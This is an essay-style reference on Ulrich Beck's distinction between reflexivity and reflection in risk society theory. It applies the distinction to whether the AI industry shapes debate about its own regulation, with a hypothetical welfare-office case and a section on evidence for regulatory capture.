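# Reflexivity without reflection: can the AI industry capture the debate about its own regulation?

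## What did Ulrich Beck mean by reflexivity, and how does it differ from reflection?

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) used the term "reflexive modernization" for a phase of history in which modernization undermines the industrial society it built. Beck taught in Munich and at the London School of Economics. He set out the idea in *Risikogesellschaft*, published in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl reactor accident. The sociologists Scott Lash and Brian Wynne write in their introduction to the English edition, *Risk Society* (1992), that the book sold some 60,000 copies in five years. Very few other works of post-war social science have sold so well.

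Beck used "reflexivity" to mean a society's unplanned confrontation with the side effects of its own modernization, whether or not anyone understands them. Reflection is the deliberate examination of modernization, including its aims and alternatives. A country can therefore be highly reflexive with hardly any reflection.

### From industrial society to risk society

Beck describes industrial society as one in which people fought mainly over how wealth was distributed and what could justify unequal shares. In a risk society, the central conflicts are over hazards produced by its own technology and industry. Beck names two conditions for this change. First, rising productivity and the welfare state have to reduce material need until the struggle to meet basic needs no longer crowds out everything else. Second, hazards have to grow with the productive forces to an unprecedented scale. He thought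 the rich countries of the West were partway through this change, with conflicts over wealth continuing alongside the new ones over risk.

Beck (1986) distinguishes the risks Columbus took on his own account from those of nuclear fission and the storage of radioactive waste, which endanger everyone. In *Living in the world risk society*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Beck (2006) explained the difference more fully. The newer hazards cross borders and can lie dormant for generations, as nuclear waste does. Nobody can calculate their consequences with confidence, because part of the danger lies in what scientists do not yet know. An insurer can pay for a burnt factory, but no money can make up for the worst of the newer hazards, such as an irreversibly altered climate.

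One of the cases in that lecture is CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons), a family of cooling agents. Gill (1999) recounts in *Reflexive Modernisierung und technisch-industriell erzeugte Umweltprobleme*, a study of how industrial countries have dealt with pollution, that manufacturers adopted CFCs because the earlier coolant, ammonia, had too many unpleasant effects on people nearby. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them perfectly safe by the standards of the day but also let them last long enough to build up in the atmosphere unnoticed. In 1974, about forty-five years after CFCs were discovered, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that they were destroying the stratospheric ozone layer, which would let more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground.

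The engineers had solved a real problem well, and by the standards of the time nobody had made a mistake. Beck insists throughout that the hazards of a risk society come from the successes of modernization, and that more modernization of the same kind brings more hazards.

Beck also held that such hazards cut across class, and he called smog "democratic". Gill thinks this is too sweeping, because soot, noise and factory poisons fall mostly on poorer people, who live and work beside the source, while the better-off move away or keep the plant out of their neighbourhood. Only the pollution that tall chimneys and worldwide sales spread everywhere also reaches elites, and Gill sees this as one reason more far-reaching responses became possible. Beck later softened his claim, writing in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009) that climate change is both hierarchical and democratic.

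### The definition of 1994

In *Risk Society*, Beck wrote that modernization "is becoming its own theme", which sounds very much like reflection. He distinguished reflexivity from reflection more sharply in his essay for *Reflexive Modernization* (1994), a book he wrote with Lash and the British sociologist Anthony Giddens. There he uses "reflexivity" to mean the "autonomous, undesired and unseen, transition from industrial to risk society" (quoted in Caetano, *Reflexivity and social change*, 2014), and says he chose the word to contrast it with reflection.

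"Autonomous" means that no one has to decide on the transition. Firms, laboratories and households carry on as before, with more output, more trade and more research, and the combined effect of their ordinary activity changes the society they live in. Beck writes that industrial society leaves "via the back stairs of side effects", rather than through the revolution or election that older social theory expected. He adds in 1994 that risk society is not an option that people could have chosen or rejected.

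The transition is "undesired" because the harm is a by-product. Refrigerator makers wanted to keep food cold, and nobody intended to thin the ozone layer. Beck distinguishes such harm from terrorism, where someone intends the catastrophe.

Beck differs from most other writers on the subject in his emphasis on unseen hazards. He explains in *World at Risk* (2008) that people cannot sense many of the newer hazards and learn of them only through scientific tests. The harm continues even before anyone runs the test.

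Beck calls the whole process self-confrontation. He means something closer to a collision, as when a sleepwalker hits a wall, than to facing up to a problem, which is what "confront" usually means. On this reading, the reflexivity of CFCs began when gas first leaked from the first refrigerators, some decades before Rowland and Molina, and it didn't require anyone to be aware of it. The chemical effects came back on the industrial countries first, and the alarm, the arguments and the costs followed later.

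Gill reads Beck as saying that reflexivity is necessary for reflection but not sufficient. First, side effects pile up that nobody intended or steered. Conflict over them may then lead to reflection, in which people bring the conflict into public view and perhaps restrain themselves. In Beck's 2009 account, disasters and the fear of them discredit institutions' repeated promises of safety, experts and counter-experts contradict each other in public, and at some point people see that the bodies responsible for controlling a danger also helped to cause it. But they may not get that far. Beck lists three possible reactions to a risk that seems to be everywhere: denial, apathy and transformation, which is the one he hoped for.

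With CFCs, something like reflection did follow. Rowland and Molina published before anyone had observed the damage. Consumers boycotted spray cans that used the gas as a propellant, and the American company DuPont, the most important producer, began to look for substitutes. Governments agreed to end CFC production worldwide under the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989. But the reflection was fairly narrow. Gill notes that the agreement came after DuPont's research had produced results. The question was which chemical to use, and nobody had to reconsider what the chemicals were for.

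Elsewhere the hazards grew and no examination followed. Beck had once written of an "objective counter-power of danger", as if a large enough threat would force a response by itself. Gill rejects this, and his evidence is hard to dispute. The Soviet Union and India built industry with enormous destructive potential before they had much capacity to examine it, and he says this resulted in Chernobyl and the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal. When officials ignore early signs, the hazard grows and becomes harder to fight, and the damage can even reduce the wealth a country would need to fight it. Gill argues that prosperity, democracy, wider education and competent administration made reflection possible in the older industrial countries, not the size of the danger.

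People can also reflect and keep quiet about it. In their introduction to *Risk Society*, Lash and Wynne describe sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. Rain had brought radioactive caesium from Chernobyl down on their hills, and the contamination lasted far longer than scientists had predicted. Many farmers began, with good reason, to suspect the nearby nuclear plant at Sellafield. But many also had relatives or friends who worked there, and in long interviews they were reluctant to voice the suspicion. An opinion poll might well have recorded them as content.

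### Giddens, Lash and Latour

Beck's co-authors used the word "reflexivity" to mean different things. Giddens defined it as the exposure of nearly all social activity to "chronic revision in the light of new information or knowledge". A couple who marry with the divorce statistics in mind are reflexive in this sense. In the case of the ozone layer, reflexivity in Giddens's sense began in 1974, when a new finding led people to revise what they bought and made, but in Beck's sense it had already been under way for decades.

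Beck discusses the disagreement in "Knowledge or Unawareness?", an essay in *World Risk Society* (1999). In his account, Giddens and Lash treat knowledge as the medium of reflexive modernization, whereas he argues that it takes place through what people do not know or would rather not know, which he calls unawareness.

Giddens and Beck also disagree about experts. According to Caetano, Giddens thinks that once family, religion and local custom have lost their influence, people find stability by trusting expert systems, such as medicine or engineering, whose workings they cannot check. Beck expects people to distrust these systems. The two also identify different causes. Giddens sees choice and knowledge replacing tradition, while Beck points to the institutions of the industrial welfare state, above all schools and the labour market, which pulled people out of inherited settings and left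 them to put together lives of their own.

Lash thought both of them too utilitarian. He wanted to add an aesthetic side to reflexivity, one that works through images and symbols as well as facts, and he located it in the networks that carry information. People with access to those networks become the "winners of reflexivity" and people without access become the losers. Giddens answered that signs can hardly affect anyone who does not also understand them. Caetano agrees with Giddens, and she doubts that any group lacks reflexivity altogether. Lash's distinction between winners and losers is still of some use for Beck's question, because it helps us ask who can learn about a side effect at all.

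In 2003 Beck adopted the French sociologist Bruno Latour's definition of "reflexive", which signals no increase in mastery or consciousness, only "a heightened awareness that mastery is impossible". Caetano finds this hard to understand, and it is difficult to reconcile with the 1994 definition, because an unseen transition involves no awareness, whereas Latour's moderns at least know that they are not in control. Latour's definition does rule out the idea that a reflexive society is one that has grown wiser.

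### Who defines a risk, and who answers for it

If hazards can go unseen for decades, the rules for recognising them matter a great deal. Beck calls these rules, and the institutions that apply them, relations of definition. They determine what counts as a risk, who must prove it and who pays. He modelled the term on Karl Marx's relations of production, because both kinds of relations give some people power over others. Beck breaks the concept down into questions to ask about any actual dispute. Who decides that a product is hazardous, and does responsibility lie with those who make it, those who profit from it or those whom it may harm? What sort of knowledge is admissible, and who may demand information from whom? What counts as proof when all the evidence is contested and probabilistic? Who decides on compensation?

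A British dispute that Lash and Wynne recount in *Risk Society* illustrates such rules. Farm workers complained that herbicides were making them ill. The government referred the matter to its Pesticides Advisory Committee, whose members, mostly toxicologists, consulted the laboratory literature and reported that there was no risk. The workers returned with a larger dossier of medical cases, which the committee dismissed as anecdote. Under public pressure the committee looked again and still found no danger, but this time on the condition that the herbicide was produced and used correctly. The workers were the experts on how it was used. They knew that the instructions had often rubbed off or gone missing, that the right spraying gear and protective clothing were frequently unavailable, and that farms sprayed in the wrong weather when they were in a hurry.

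This could all have happened without anyone lying or taking money. The committee asked about the substance in a laboratory, a question it knew how to answer. The workers were asking about its use on a farm, and their evidence never met the committee's standard. According to Lash and Wynne, the two sides ended up trading accusations of irrationality and corruption, and nobody discussed the assumptions about farm life behind the committee's verdict.

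Organized irresponsibility is Beck's term for arrangements in which many parties produce a hazard together and no one has to answer for it. He developed it in an argument with the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw modern society as a set of separate systems, each with its own logic, based on prices in the economy, majorities in politics, guilt in law and truth in science. Luhmann inferred that each system can register an ecological threat only in its own terms. Beck accepted much of this description but concluded, more critically, that these systems cannot cope with the problems they create, because the hazard falls outside every office's area of competence. His example is the global financial market. No single player can change where the money flows, no world government exists to restrain it, and no country can seal itself off. Yet people lost their jobs and businesses in the Asian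 financial crisis, and the middle classes suffered most.

Gill disputes Beck's use of this idea as an explanation. He argues that a scandal over pollution requires instruments that can measure it and standards by which to condemn it. So a society may argue constantly about risk because people have begun to demand responsibility and to organize it. Environmental campaigners then see irresponsibility everywhere because they have raised the standard. Both accounts can be true of different cases, and Beck's fits best where nobody has the power to correct a problem that everybody can see, as in finance.

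The last of these terms is sub-politics, which refers to decisions that shape society but are made outside parliament, in firms, laboratories or citizens' movements. Beck observes that industrial societies established democracy and then exempted innovation from it. They treat new technology as progress and leave decisions about it to business and science, without putting them to a vote. The CFC case involves sub-politics by both a company and citizens. A chemical company decided what would cool the world's food, and later what might replace it. Shoppers put pressure on that company when they stopped buying spray cans, well before any treaty existed.

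### Science turned on its own products

In Beck's theory, science is both a source of the hazards and the only means of detecting many of them. For example, chemists discovered that CFCs, one of their own field's successes, were damaging the ozone layer.

Beck argues that for a long time scientists doubted the things they studied but not the foundations or consequences of their research. In reflexive modernization, doubt extends to these as well. As everyone, including campaigners, starts to use scientific arguments, those arguments lose their aura. People cannot sense radiation, for example, so a reactor's opponents need physicists as much as its operator does. Each side hires experts, who then disagree in public.

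Gill uses gene technology to show where this leads. Regulators in rich countries let it advance in steps, from the laboratory to limited field trials and then to the market, and each permit drew on what the previous step had shown. The plan was sensible, but every completed step raised new questions about how an altered organism would behave in the next, more complicated setting, as officials and industry representatives admitted. Almost every market approval up to that time ended in a dispute that a vote had to settle. Gill calls this a dilemma because people in a conflict over technology need scientific knowledge more than ever to justify what they want, but that knowledge is no longer enough to tell them what to do.

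Science, business and government lose public standing as a result. They move, in Beck's words, "from trustee to suspect", as people who once saw them as managers of risk begin to see them as sources of it. Attempts at reassurance can make this worse. Beck mentions ministers who jump into rivers or feed their children hamburgers to prove that all is safe, and every later accident then counts against that promise.

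### Is the theory clear, and is it true?

The most common complaint about Beck's vocabulary is that it is unclear. Caetano writes that his reflexivity seems to refer to a reflex more than to anything normally called reflexivity, and that he never cleared the matter up. A reflex is roughly what Beck meant. Caetano studies personal reflexivity, the capacity of individuals to consider themselves in relation to their circumstances, so she was bound to be dissatisfied with a concept that doesn't require anyone to think. But she has a point about the wording. Lash and Wynne, introducing Beck's own book, use "reflexive" for a learning process in which experts examine their hidden assumptions, which is close to what Beck would call reflection. Beck himself wrote in 2009 that unreflected self-confrontation turns into reflexive modernization "in the narrower sense" once conflict makes people conscious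 of the problem. This partly clarifies the term, but it applies "reflexive" to the conscious stage, the opposite of what he had done fifteen years earlier.

Gill also notes that Beck uses "reflexivity" inconsistently, sometimes for physical events, such as gas reaching the stratosphere, and sometimes for social ones, such as organizations in conflict over it. Gill would separate the two and use "reflection" only for the point at which people settle a complaint by accepting it or by rejecting it with reasons.

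An unsettled question underlies this, namely whether risks exist independently of people or people construct them. The "counter-power of danger" is a realist idea, but in 2009 Beck states flatly that "there is no ontology of risk" and that risks do not exist independently, as things do. His best defence is a distinction he drew in 2006 between a catastrophe and a risk, where risk is the anticipation of catastrophe and so requires somebody to anticipate it. The distinction helps, but if a risk exists only once people anticipate a catastrophe, then the unseen damage of the CFC years was not yet a risk, and "risk society" becomes a strange name for something that developed without anyone noticing.

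Critics also complain that the theory has little evidence behind it. Beck conceded this in the preface to *Risk Society*, where he wrote that the book does not proceed as empirical social research and comes "without any methodological safeguards". He compared himself to someone in the early nineteenth century trying to make out the industrial age behind the façade of a fading feudal order. Caetano is unpersuaded, and cites British and Portuguese research in which class, family and gender still shape people's lives much more than Beck's account of self-made biographies suggests. She adds that he and his co-authors generalized from particular countries and oversimplified the past.

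Beck answered his critics in several ways. His most combative reply, in 2009, was that sociologists in love with their methods could no longer notice a change of epoch. In 2006 he pointed to empirical work at the Munich research centre on reflexive modernization. His most useful reply, in 2008, was that individualization, the part of the theory that Caetano's sources test, concerns how institutions treat people, not what people feel or choose. The claim can therefore be tested, and possibly refuted, by checking whether civil rights, family law, welfare and labour-market rules increasingly address the individual instead of the group. Caetano knew a version of this answer and thought it left the substance of his argument unchanged. Beck's answer also doesn't defend the half of the theory that deals with hazards.

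Gill's study is the closest thing to a test of that half. He was responding to the sociologist Wolfgang van den Daele, who doubted that any of this was new and asked for a clear difference between the old society and the supposed new one. Gill found that much of it was old, and historians of technology have since argued this much more strongly. In Saxony in the mid-nineteenth century, smoke from state-owned silver smelters damaged farms and forests. Mining experts and forestry experts contradicted each other, and both chambers of the Saxon parliament took up the matter seven times between 1850 and 1870. From about the 1970s, the willingness to regulate on the basis of a hypothesis did seem new, as did the later willingness to take account of effects that nobody could yet specify. These changes caused real difficulties for science, law, business and politics, but as of 1999 Gill saw no essential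 break in the basic institutions of modern society.

His finding counts against Beck's claim of a new epoch more than against the distinction between reflexivity and reflection, which the Saxon case illustrates rather well. People deliberated about the smoke only after it had done damage. After two decades of petitions, expert reports, compensation payments and filters, the main remedy was to build taller chimneys, which spread the same smoke over a larger area.

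## How could a society debate AI constantly and still not reflect on it?

Beck wrote about reactors, chemicals and gene technology. His discussion of risk society does not deal with AI, as Følstad and Brandtzaeg, in *Risk Society and AI*, observe in a position paper of 2025. The argument that AI policy shows reflexivity without reflection is therefore an inference from his theory. It has five steps:

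1. AI produces side effects that nobody intended.
2. These effects come back on governments, companies and other institutions as complaints, lawsuits and lost trust, and the institutions have to respond.
3. The companies that profit from AI hold most of the knowledge and the means that a response requires.
4. The response therefore repairs the public's acceptance of AI.
5. The aims of AI, and the alternatives to it, go unexamined.

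If this is right, a country could hold monthly hearings on AI and publish dozens of ethical principles, yet still have reflected very little. Heavy debate would mainly be evidence for step 2, since people tend to argue about a technology once it has begun to trouble them. None of this requires anyone to act in bad faith, and neither did the dispute over herbicides.

Steps 1 to 3 are empirical claims, and step 1 is easy to support. *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, by the sociologists White and Lidskog (2021), lists several well-known cases. In 2015 Google's image software labelled a Black couple as gorillas, and in 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, outcomes that nobody at either company wanted.

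Institutions did respond, as step 2 predicts. Researchers founded the field of fair machine learning and an annual conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. White and Lidskog call such efforts commendable but think they seek technical solutions to social problems with long histories. Engineers can stop the insult by deleting the label "gorilla", but that doesn't address the history that made it an insult. Step 2 is only a tendency, though, because institutions can also deny or ignore a problem.

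Step 3 is weaker than it looks. White and Lidskog argue that even developers cannot fully know their own systems, because nobody can directly read the patterns a neural network learns in training. They cite a student of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell who trained a model to tell photographs of animals from other photographs. The model had learned to detect the blurred backgrounds that photographers use to make an animal stand out. If developers often understand their own systems this poorly, they can hardly have a monopoly on understanding AI.

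The companies do have access to their systems. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that a bank or hospital that buys AI remains accountable for the results, while the vendor controls the model, its training data and its updates. Adding committees and audits doesn't close that gap, and Frimpong thinks it can make matters worse by scattering authority over more departments. He offers this as a hypothesis for others to test and has no data of his own. But the point about access is plausible, and it is enough to support a weaker form of step 3, in which outsiders need the companies' cooperation to learn more about the systems, even though the companies may not understand them very well themselves. The widespread ignorance also brings AI closer to Beck's own account, in which modernization proceeds through what people do not know.

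Steps 4 and 5 are supposed to follow from the first three, but they also need two assumptions. One is that companies use their position to protect the product. The other is that nobody else, such as a parliament, a court, a newspaper or a trade union, has the resources to raise the questions companies leave out. Both are empirical and may hold in some countries but not in others.

Step 4 is also hard to test, because repairing a product and restoring people's acceptance of it look much the same to an outsider. Better brakes save lives and make people more willing to accept cars. A technical fix is therefore poor evidence of anyone's motive. Step 5 is easier to check, because one can usually find out what a committee had to decide.

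### Similar arguments about AI

The closest published argument comes from Quebec. In *L’éthique de l’intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0*, Martin (2021) describes AI ethics as a discourse of legitimation ("discours de légitimation") that produces social acceptability without giving real protection. He builds on the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis and the sociologist Michel Freitag rather than Beck. His main complaint is that ethicists arrive *a posteriori*, after others have decided to develop the technology, and draw up principles for a development they treat as inevitable.

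Martin's first example is a 2017 newspaper article by Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher who chaired Quebec's commission on ethics in science and technology. Maclure thought the fear of superintelligent machines was excessive, and he relied on researchers at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, for that judgment. The remaining question was how to share the benefits of AI while reducing risks such as bias and loss of privacy. Martin then turns to the Montreal Declaration of December 2018, a list of ten principles that followed a public consultation. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who launched it, worked closely with Mila's best-known researcher, Yoshua Bengio. Dilhac later joined Mila as an associate member and sat on a federal advisory council that Bengio chaired.

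UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, called AI a major anthropological rupture and then looked for principles that would guide the technology without hindering it. Martin objects that nobody first asked whether such a rupture was desirable.

Martin is equally critical of people who warn of catastrophe. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk both said that AI might endanger humanity, but he thinks they spoke of technology as something that develops by itself, which hides the economic system that drives it. On this view, a debate about human extinction can fail to examine the aims of AI, just as a debate about biased software can.

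Martin chose his examples to illustrate his argument, and personal ties between ethicists and engineers don't prove that other ethicists would have written different principles. A case in one of his own footnotes also weakens his argument. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Mila developed a contact-tracing app with advice from several ethicists. The Canadian government turned it down because Mila wanted to collect location data and a lot of health and demographic data. So a privacy objection, the kind Martin thinks harmless, helped stop a product. Maclure had also become less optimistic about Mila by then.

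Følstad and Brandtzaeg do use Beck, but for nearly the opposite purpose, to make AI trustworthy. They find three parallels with his theory: the risks of AI cross borders, they are diffuse and hard to predict, and neither the people responsible nor the victims form a clearly marked group. White and Lidskog report something similar from research on AI professionals, which Beck would have recognized as organized irresponsibility. The professionals were unwilling to accept full responsibility for their systems and presented themselves as go-betweens among users, regulators and the technology.

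Følstad and Brandtzaeg mention reflexive modernity once and do not separate reflexivity from reflection. They recommend that researchers share their questions, data and analyses on AI risk openly, partly "to foster public trust in AI". A sceptic will see this as step 4 stated as a goal. But open research would also give outsiders evidence they now lack, which would weaken the companies' position in step 3. The proposal could promote either acceptance or reflection, depending on whether outsiders are free to conclude that a system should be withdrawn.

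Curran (2017), in *Risk, Innovation, and Democracy in the Digital Economy*, also starts from risk society and frames the problem as one of democratic control. He argues that digital companies create "social faits accomplis", and his cases include the threat that AI will worsen unemployment and inequality. This suggests a cause for step 5 that doesn't involve persuasion. By the time a parliament considers a technology, people may have built their work and friendships around it, and they have largely lost the option of doing without it. Beck's idea of sub-politics supports a similar conclusion.

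White and Lidskog describe how companies can use critics, though they do not cite Beck. Social scientists help to legitimize AI and calm public worries. Those who tolerate industry interference risk having their work used for instrumental ends, while those who resist may be shut out. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European Union's expert group on AI, complained that industry was sidelining and diluting the objections of academic members. White and Lidskog also take up the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's call to ask whether some systems should exist at all. Their example is predictive policing, software that forecasts crime. Researchers can correct its racial bias, but if the method contradicts what is known about effective policing, the correction only makes the software "equally ineffective for all".

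White and Lidskog do not recommend walking away, however. Critics who withdraw keep their principles but lose sight of the details, and the people who remain hear less dissent. They would rather have some social scientists take part and others stay outside, with everyone admitting how much they do not know. This is sensible advice, and the ignorance they describe is less of an obstacle to reflection than it might seem, because people can always ask what a system is for, even when nobody can foresee its effects.

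### Four checks

The argument is useful only if we can tell whether an actual debate includes reflection. The four checks below were written for this reference and are partly based on Beck's questions about who defines a risk and who must prove it.

1. Who set the question? A panel that has to decide how to make a system fair will seldom report that the city doesn't need one. The question may also go to a body that few people have heard of. Unver, in *From Technocracy to Democracy*, argues that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 leaves much of the detail on acceptable risk and human oversight to standards bodies, where industry and technical experts dominate.
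2. Was it possible not to build the system, or not to deploy it? The choice has to be open before anyone signs a contract or dismisses the staff who did the work before. It is open sometimes. The AI Act itself has a class of "unacceptable" uses, which it prohibits.
3. Could the people who bear the risk bring their own evidence and criteria? The farm workers in the herbicide dispute could speak as often as they liked, but the committee applied a standard of proof that their evidence could never meet.
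4. Did the debate ever change a decision against the interest of someone who stood to gain? Canada's refusal of the Mila app would count. So would a delay, a smaller contract or a costly safeguard that the seller had opposed.

The fourth check works only over a series of decisions, because in a single case the seller's interest may coincide with the public's and neither has to lose. It is suspicious if the seller never loses in twenty cases, though that still doesn't show why. The other three checks can also mislead when officials learn to satisfy them on paper, for instance by listing "do nothing" as an option that no one intends to consider. A debate that passes all four checks may still end in a decision to go ahead.

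### One city, two procedures

Imagine a city with a backlog of 4,000 welfare applications, where families wait eleven weeks for a decision. The welfare office buys an AI system that scores each application for the likelihood of fraud, so that caseworkers can quickly approve those with low scores. Six months later, a local newspaper reports that the system wrongly flags people with several small jobs far more often than people with one employer. The mayor appoints a panel of two engineers from the vendor, a professor of ethics and the head of the welfare office, and asks them how to make the system fair.

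Only the vendor can run the tests, so the panel works from the vendor's figures. The engineers retrain the model, and the gap in wrongful flags shrinks from twelve percentage points to two. Claimants tell a public meeting about the rent they could not pay, and the panel prints their stories in an appendix. The newspaper is satisfied, and the city renews the contract.

The city responded reflexively, reacting to a side effect once it appeared. The retraining helped people with several jobs. But the mayor set the question after the purchase, and nobody considered dropping the system. Claimants told their stories, but the vendor decided how to measure success and lost nothing. Families still wait ten weeks because fraud was never the cause of the delay.

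Now suppose the same city's council asks caseworkers and a claimants' association what is going wrong before it talks to any vendor. They read 200 late files together and find that in 130 of them the office was waiting for a letter from a landlord. The council compares four options: stop requiring the letter, hire more caseworkers, buy the scoring system or change nothing. The claimants ask it to judge each option by how many weeks a wrongly refused family goes without money, which the vendor's accuracy figure does not measure. The council stops requiring the letter, hires three caseworkers and buys only a small program that spots missing documents, so the vendor loses most of the sale.

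This is the reflective version, and it would have been just as reflective if the files had pointed to fraud and the council had bought the scoring system. But the inquiry takes five months, and families have to wait until it ends. That delay is a fair argument for a quick purchase, and a vendor has good reason to make it.

### Did earlier societies know what they were doing?

The invented council learns something and then acts on it. The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz gives reasons to doubt that people usually act on what they learn. In *The Lessons of Disasters*, an essay published two months after the 2011 Fukushima accident, he argues that nineteenth-century Europeans understood that their new technologies were dangerous, debated them at length and "knowingly chose to go ahead regardless".

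His examples don't fit easily with the picture of a naive industrial age. In 1800, when doctors were testing the new smallpox vaccine, the physician Marcus Herz called for a halt until they had studied its effects over at least two generations. In 1822 the French government asked its prefects whether deforestation had changed the climate. Parisians argued over whether an exploding gas tank could destroy the city, and people in Marseille brought hundreds of lawsuits over acid pollution from soda factories. In 1855 the lawyer Eugène Huzar published a book on the end of the world through science. He soon also warned that factories, railways and steamboats would emit trillions of cubic metres of carbon gases and might disturb "the harmony of the world".

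Fressoz thinks regulation often helped industry proceed. Toxicologists warned in the late 1940s that some synthetic chemicals raise the risk of cancer at any dose, and in 1958 the United States banned their residues from food. But from the 1970s regulators turned to cost-benefit analysis and set "acceptable" daily intakes. Fressoz argues that because no dose was harmless, they were in effect approving a certain rate of cancer for economic reasons. He also cites fisheries, where governments adopted a "maximum sustainable yield" based on simple models of fish stocks. The world catch rose from 20 million tons in 1950 to 80 million in 1970. The models left out the structure of the fish population and the decline of the surrounding ecosystem, and many stocks later collapsed.

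His later book, *Happy Apocalypse*, extends the argument back into the eighteenth century. According to the bookseller Akademika's description, it traces how the polluter-pays principle arose as a way to legitimize the chemical industry. Evens (2025) notes in a review that the book's evidence comes from France and Great Britain. Its argument may therefore not hold for countries that industrialized later or under other governments.

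This seriously weakens Beck's periodization. If people were already arguing about unpredictable, man-made and even global hazards in the 1850s, then there was never a first modernity that was blind to its side effects. Culver, who values Beck's insights, likewise suggests in *Historicizing Risk* that awareness and management of risk have long been central to human society.

Beck's defenders can partly answer Fressoz by pointing out that he takes "reflexive" to mean that a society questions its own dynamics, which is closer to what Beck called reflection. Beck's 1994 definition requires no awareness, so a Parisian of 1822 could be living through reflexivity whether or not he worried about gas. But Beck also called the transition "unseen", and quite a few people evidently saw it. His early talk of modernization becoming its own theme had also encouraged Fressoz's reading.

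Fressoz's history strengthens the worry about AI and also changes it. In the five-step argument, the trouble is that aims go unexamined. But some of the doctors and lawyers Fressoz describes did examine the aims, proposed alternatives, and lost. A society could therefore pass the first three checks and go ahead as before. Although Fressoz does not discuss AI policy, his account of thresholds suggests that an official limit on a system's error rate could protect people from the worst products while also turning a disputed practice into an approved one.

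The history also contains some evidence on the other side. In 1822 the French interior minister banned steam engines near inhabited places before they had caused any trouble, which presumably cost their owners something. In an earlier article, *Beck Back in the Nineteenth Century* (2007), Fressoz argues that what people usually call resistance to progress was crucial in shaping safer technologies in every case he studied, a more hopeful view than that of the 2011 essay. Opponents of gas and chemicals seldom stopped anything, but their efforts made their neighbours safer.

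Going ahead despite objections isn't always a mistake, either. A society that gave in to every warning would have reflected no better than one that ignored them all. Herz's moratorium would have delayed smallpox vaccination by decades, and a great many more people would have died. Huzar was right to worry about carbon, but he also feared that coal mining would tilt the Earth's axis.

Fressoz ends with Japan, which before 2011 had elections, a free press, an organized green movement and some of the strictest environmental standards in the world, and still built several dozen reactors on earthquake-prone islands. Under the five-step argument, the explanation would be the people who profited from the reactors. But many Japanese may simply have wanted the electricity and accepted the risk. To choose between these explanations, one would have to show that the industry steered the decision away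 from what the public wanted or needed, and its profits alone don't show that.

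## What is regulatory capture, and what would prove it?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Influence is much broader. A company that answers a ministry's consultation or wins an argument with an official has influenced policy, and may well have improved it.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the young federal body that supervised the railroads. Olney thought the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and he expected it to adopt the railroads' views as it grew older. Scholars have often quoted his letter as proof of capture. But *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) points out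 that the letter shows only that one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted capture.

### Why five firms can beat 300 million people

The economist George Stigler gave the theory its best-known form by analysing regulation in terms of supply and demand (Stigler, 1971). Industries want things that only a state can provide, such as money or protection from new competitors, and politicians supply them in return for support. His examples included occupational licences and state limits on truck weights. He concluded that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on it.

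According to the online magazine ProMarket (2021), Stigler borrowed a crucial step in his reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

Suppose a proposed rule would cost five firms $200 million each and be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. Its benefits would total $3 billion and its costs $1 billion, so the rule is well worth having. If a $10 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, the campaign is worth 20 per cent of $200 million, or $40 million, to each firm. Any one of the five would therefore gladly pay for the whole campaign alone.

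The same campaign costs the average citizen $2 in expected benefits. Hardly anyone would give up an evening for $2, and one more letter to a legislator would make almost no difference. The citizens could match the firms' budget with a little over three cents each, but someone would have to collect the money, and people who didn't pay would benefit from the rule just as much as those who did. So only the firms have a reason to lobby, even though nobody has taken a bribe.

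The example leaves out people who join campaigns out of conviction and politicians who build careers on causes whose beneficiaries are too scattered to organize. Governments have also cleaned up air and water against the wishes of powerful industries. An essay in ProMarket on the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, with his most famous sentence as the main example.

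The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, now defends a less absolute version of it. He observes that even rules that protect the public can reduce competition, according to *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2022). Large companies can bear the cost of drug trials more easily than small ones, and many small American banks disappeared after the financial reforms of 2010. A rule can therefore give big firms an advantage even if nobody designed it to.

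Later theorists added more ways an industry could get what it wants. Dal Bó's review *Regulatory Capture* (2006) covers models of lobbying through information, coercive pressure and "revolving doors", in which people move between an agency and the industry it regulates. In the models of coercive pressure, a firm threatens political or legal retaliation, and a regulator who would like to serve the public backs down. There was much less evidence than theory. Dal Bó called the evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce", and Moss and Carpenter thought this was still broadly true in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to their book.

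### What a critic has to show

Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process or result in which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that other people could show to be mistaken.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
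3. Show that the industry meant to bring about this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Suppose a legislature rejects the invented rule after the firms' campaign. The comparison of $3 billion with $1 billion is a usable account of the public interest because an opponent can dispute the figures. The firms might reply that the rule would also delay a product worth $15 to each person, and if they are right, the legislature made the correct choice. A critic would next have to show that legislators had been ready to pass the rule before the campaign began. Even then, they may have changed their minds because a recession started in the same month. The critic's case would be stronger if legislators who met the firms switched sides more often than similar colleagues who did not. A single vote still wouldn't prove capture, since the definition covers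 only what happens consistently or repeatedly.

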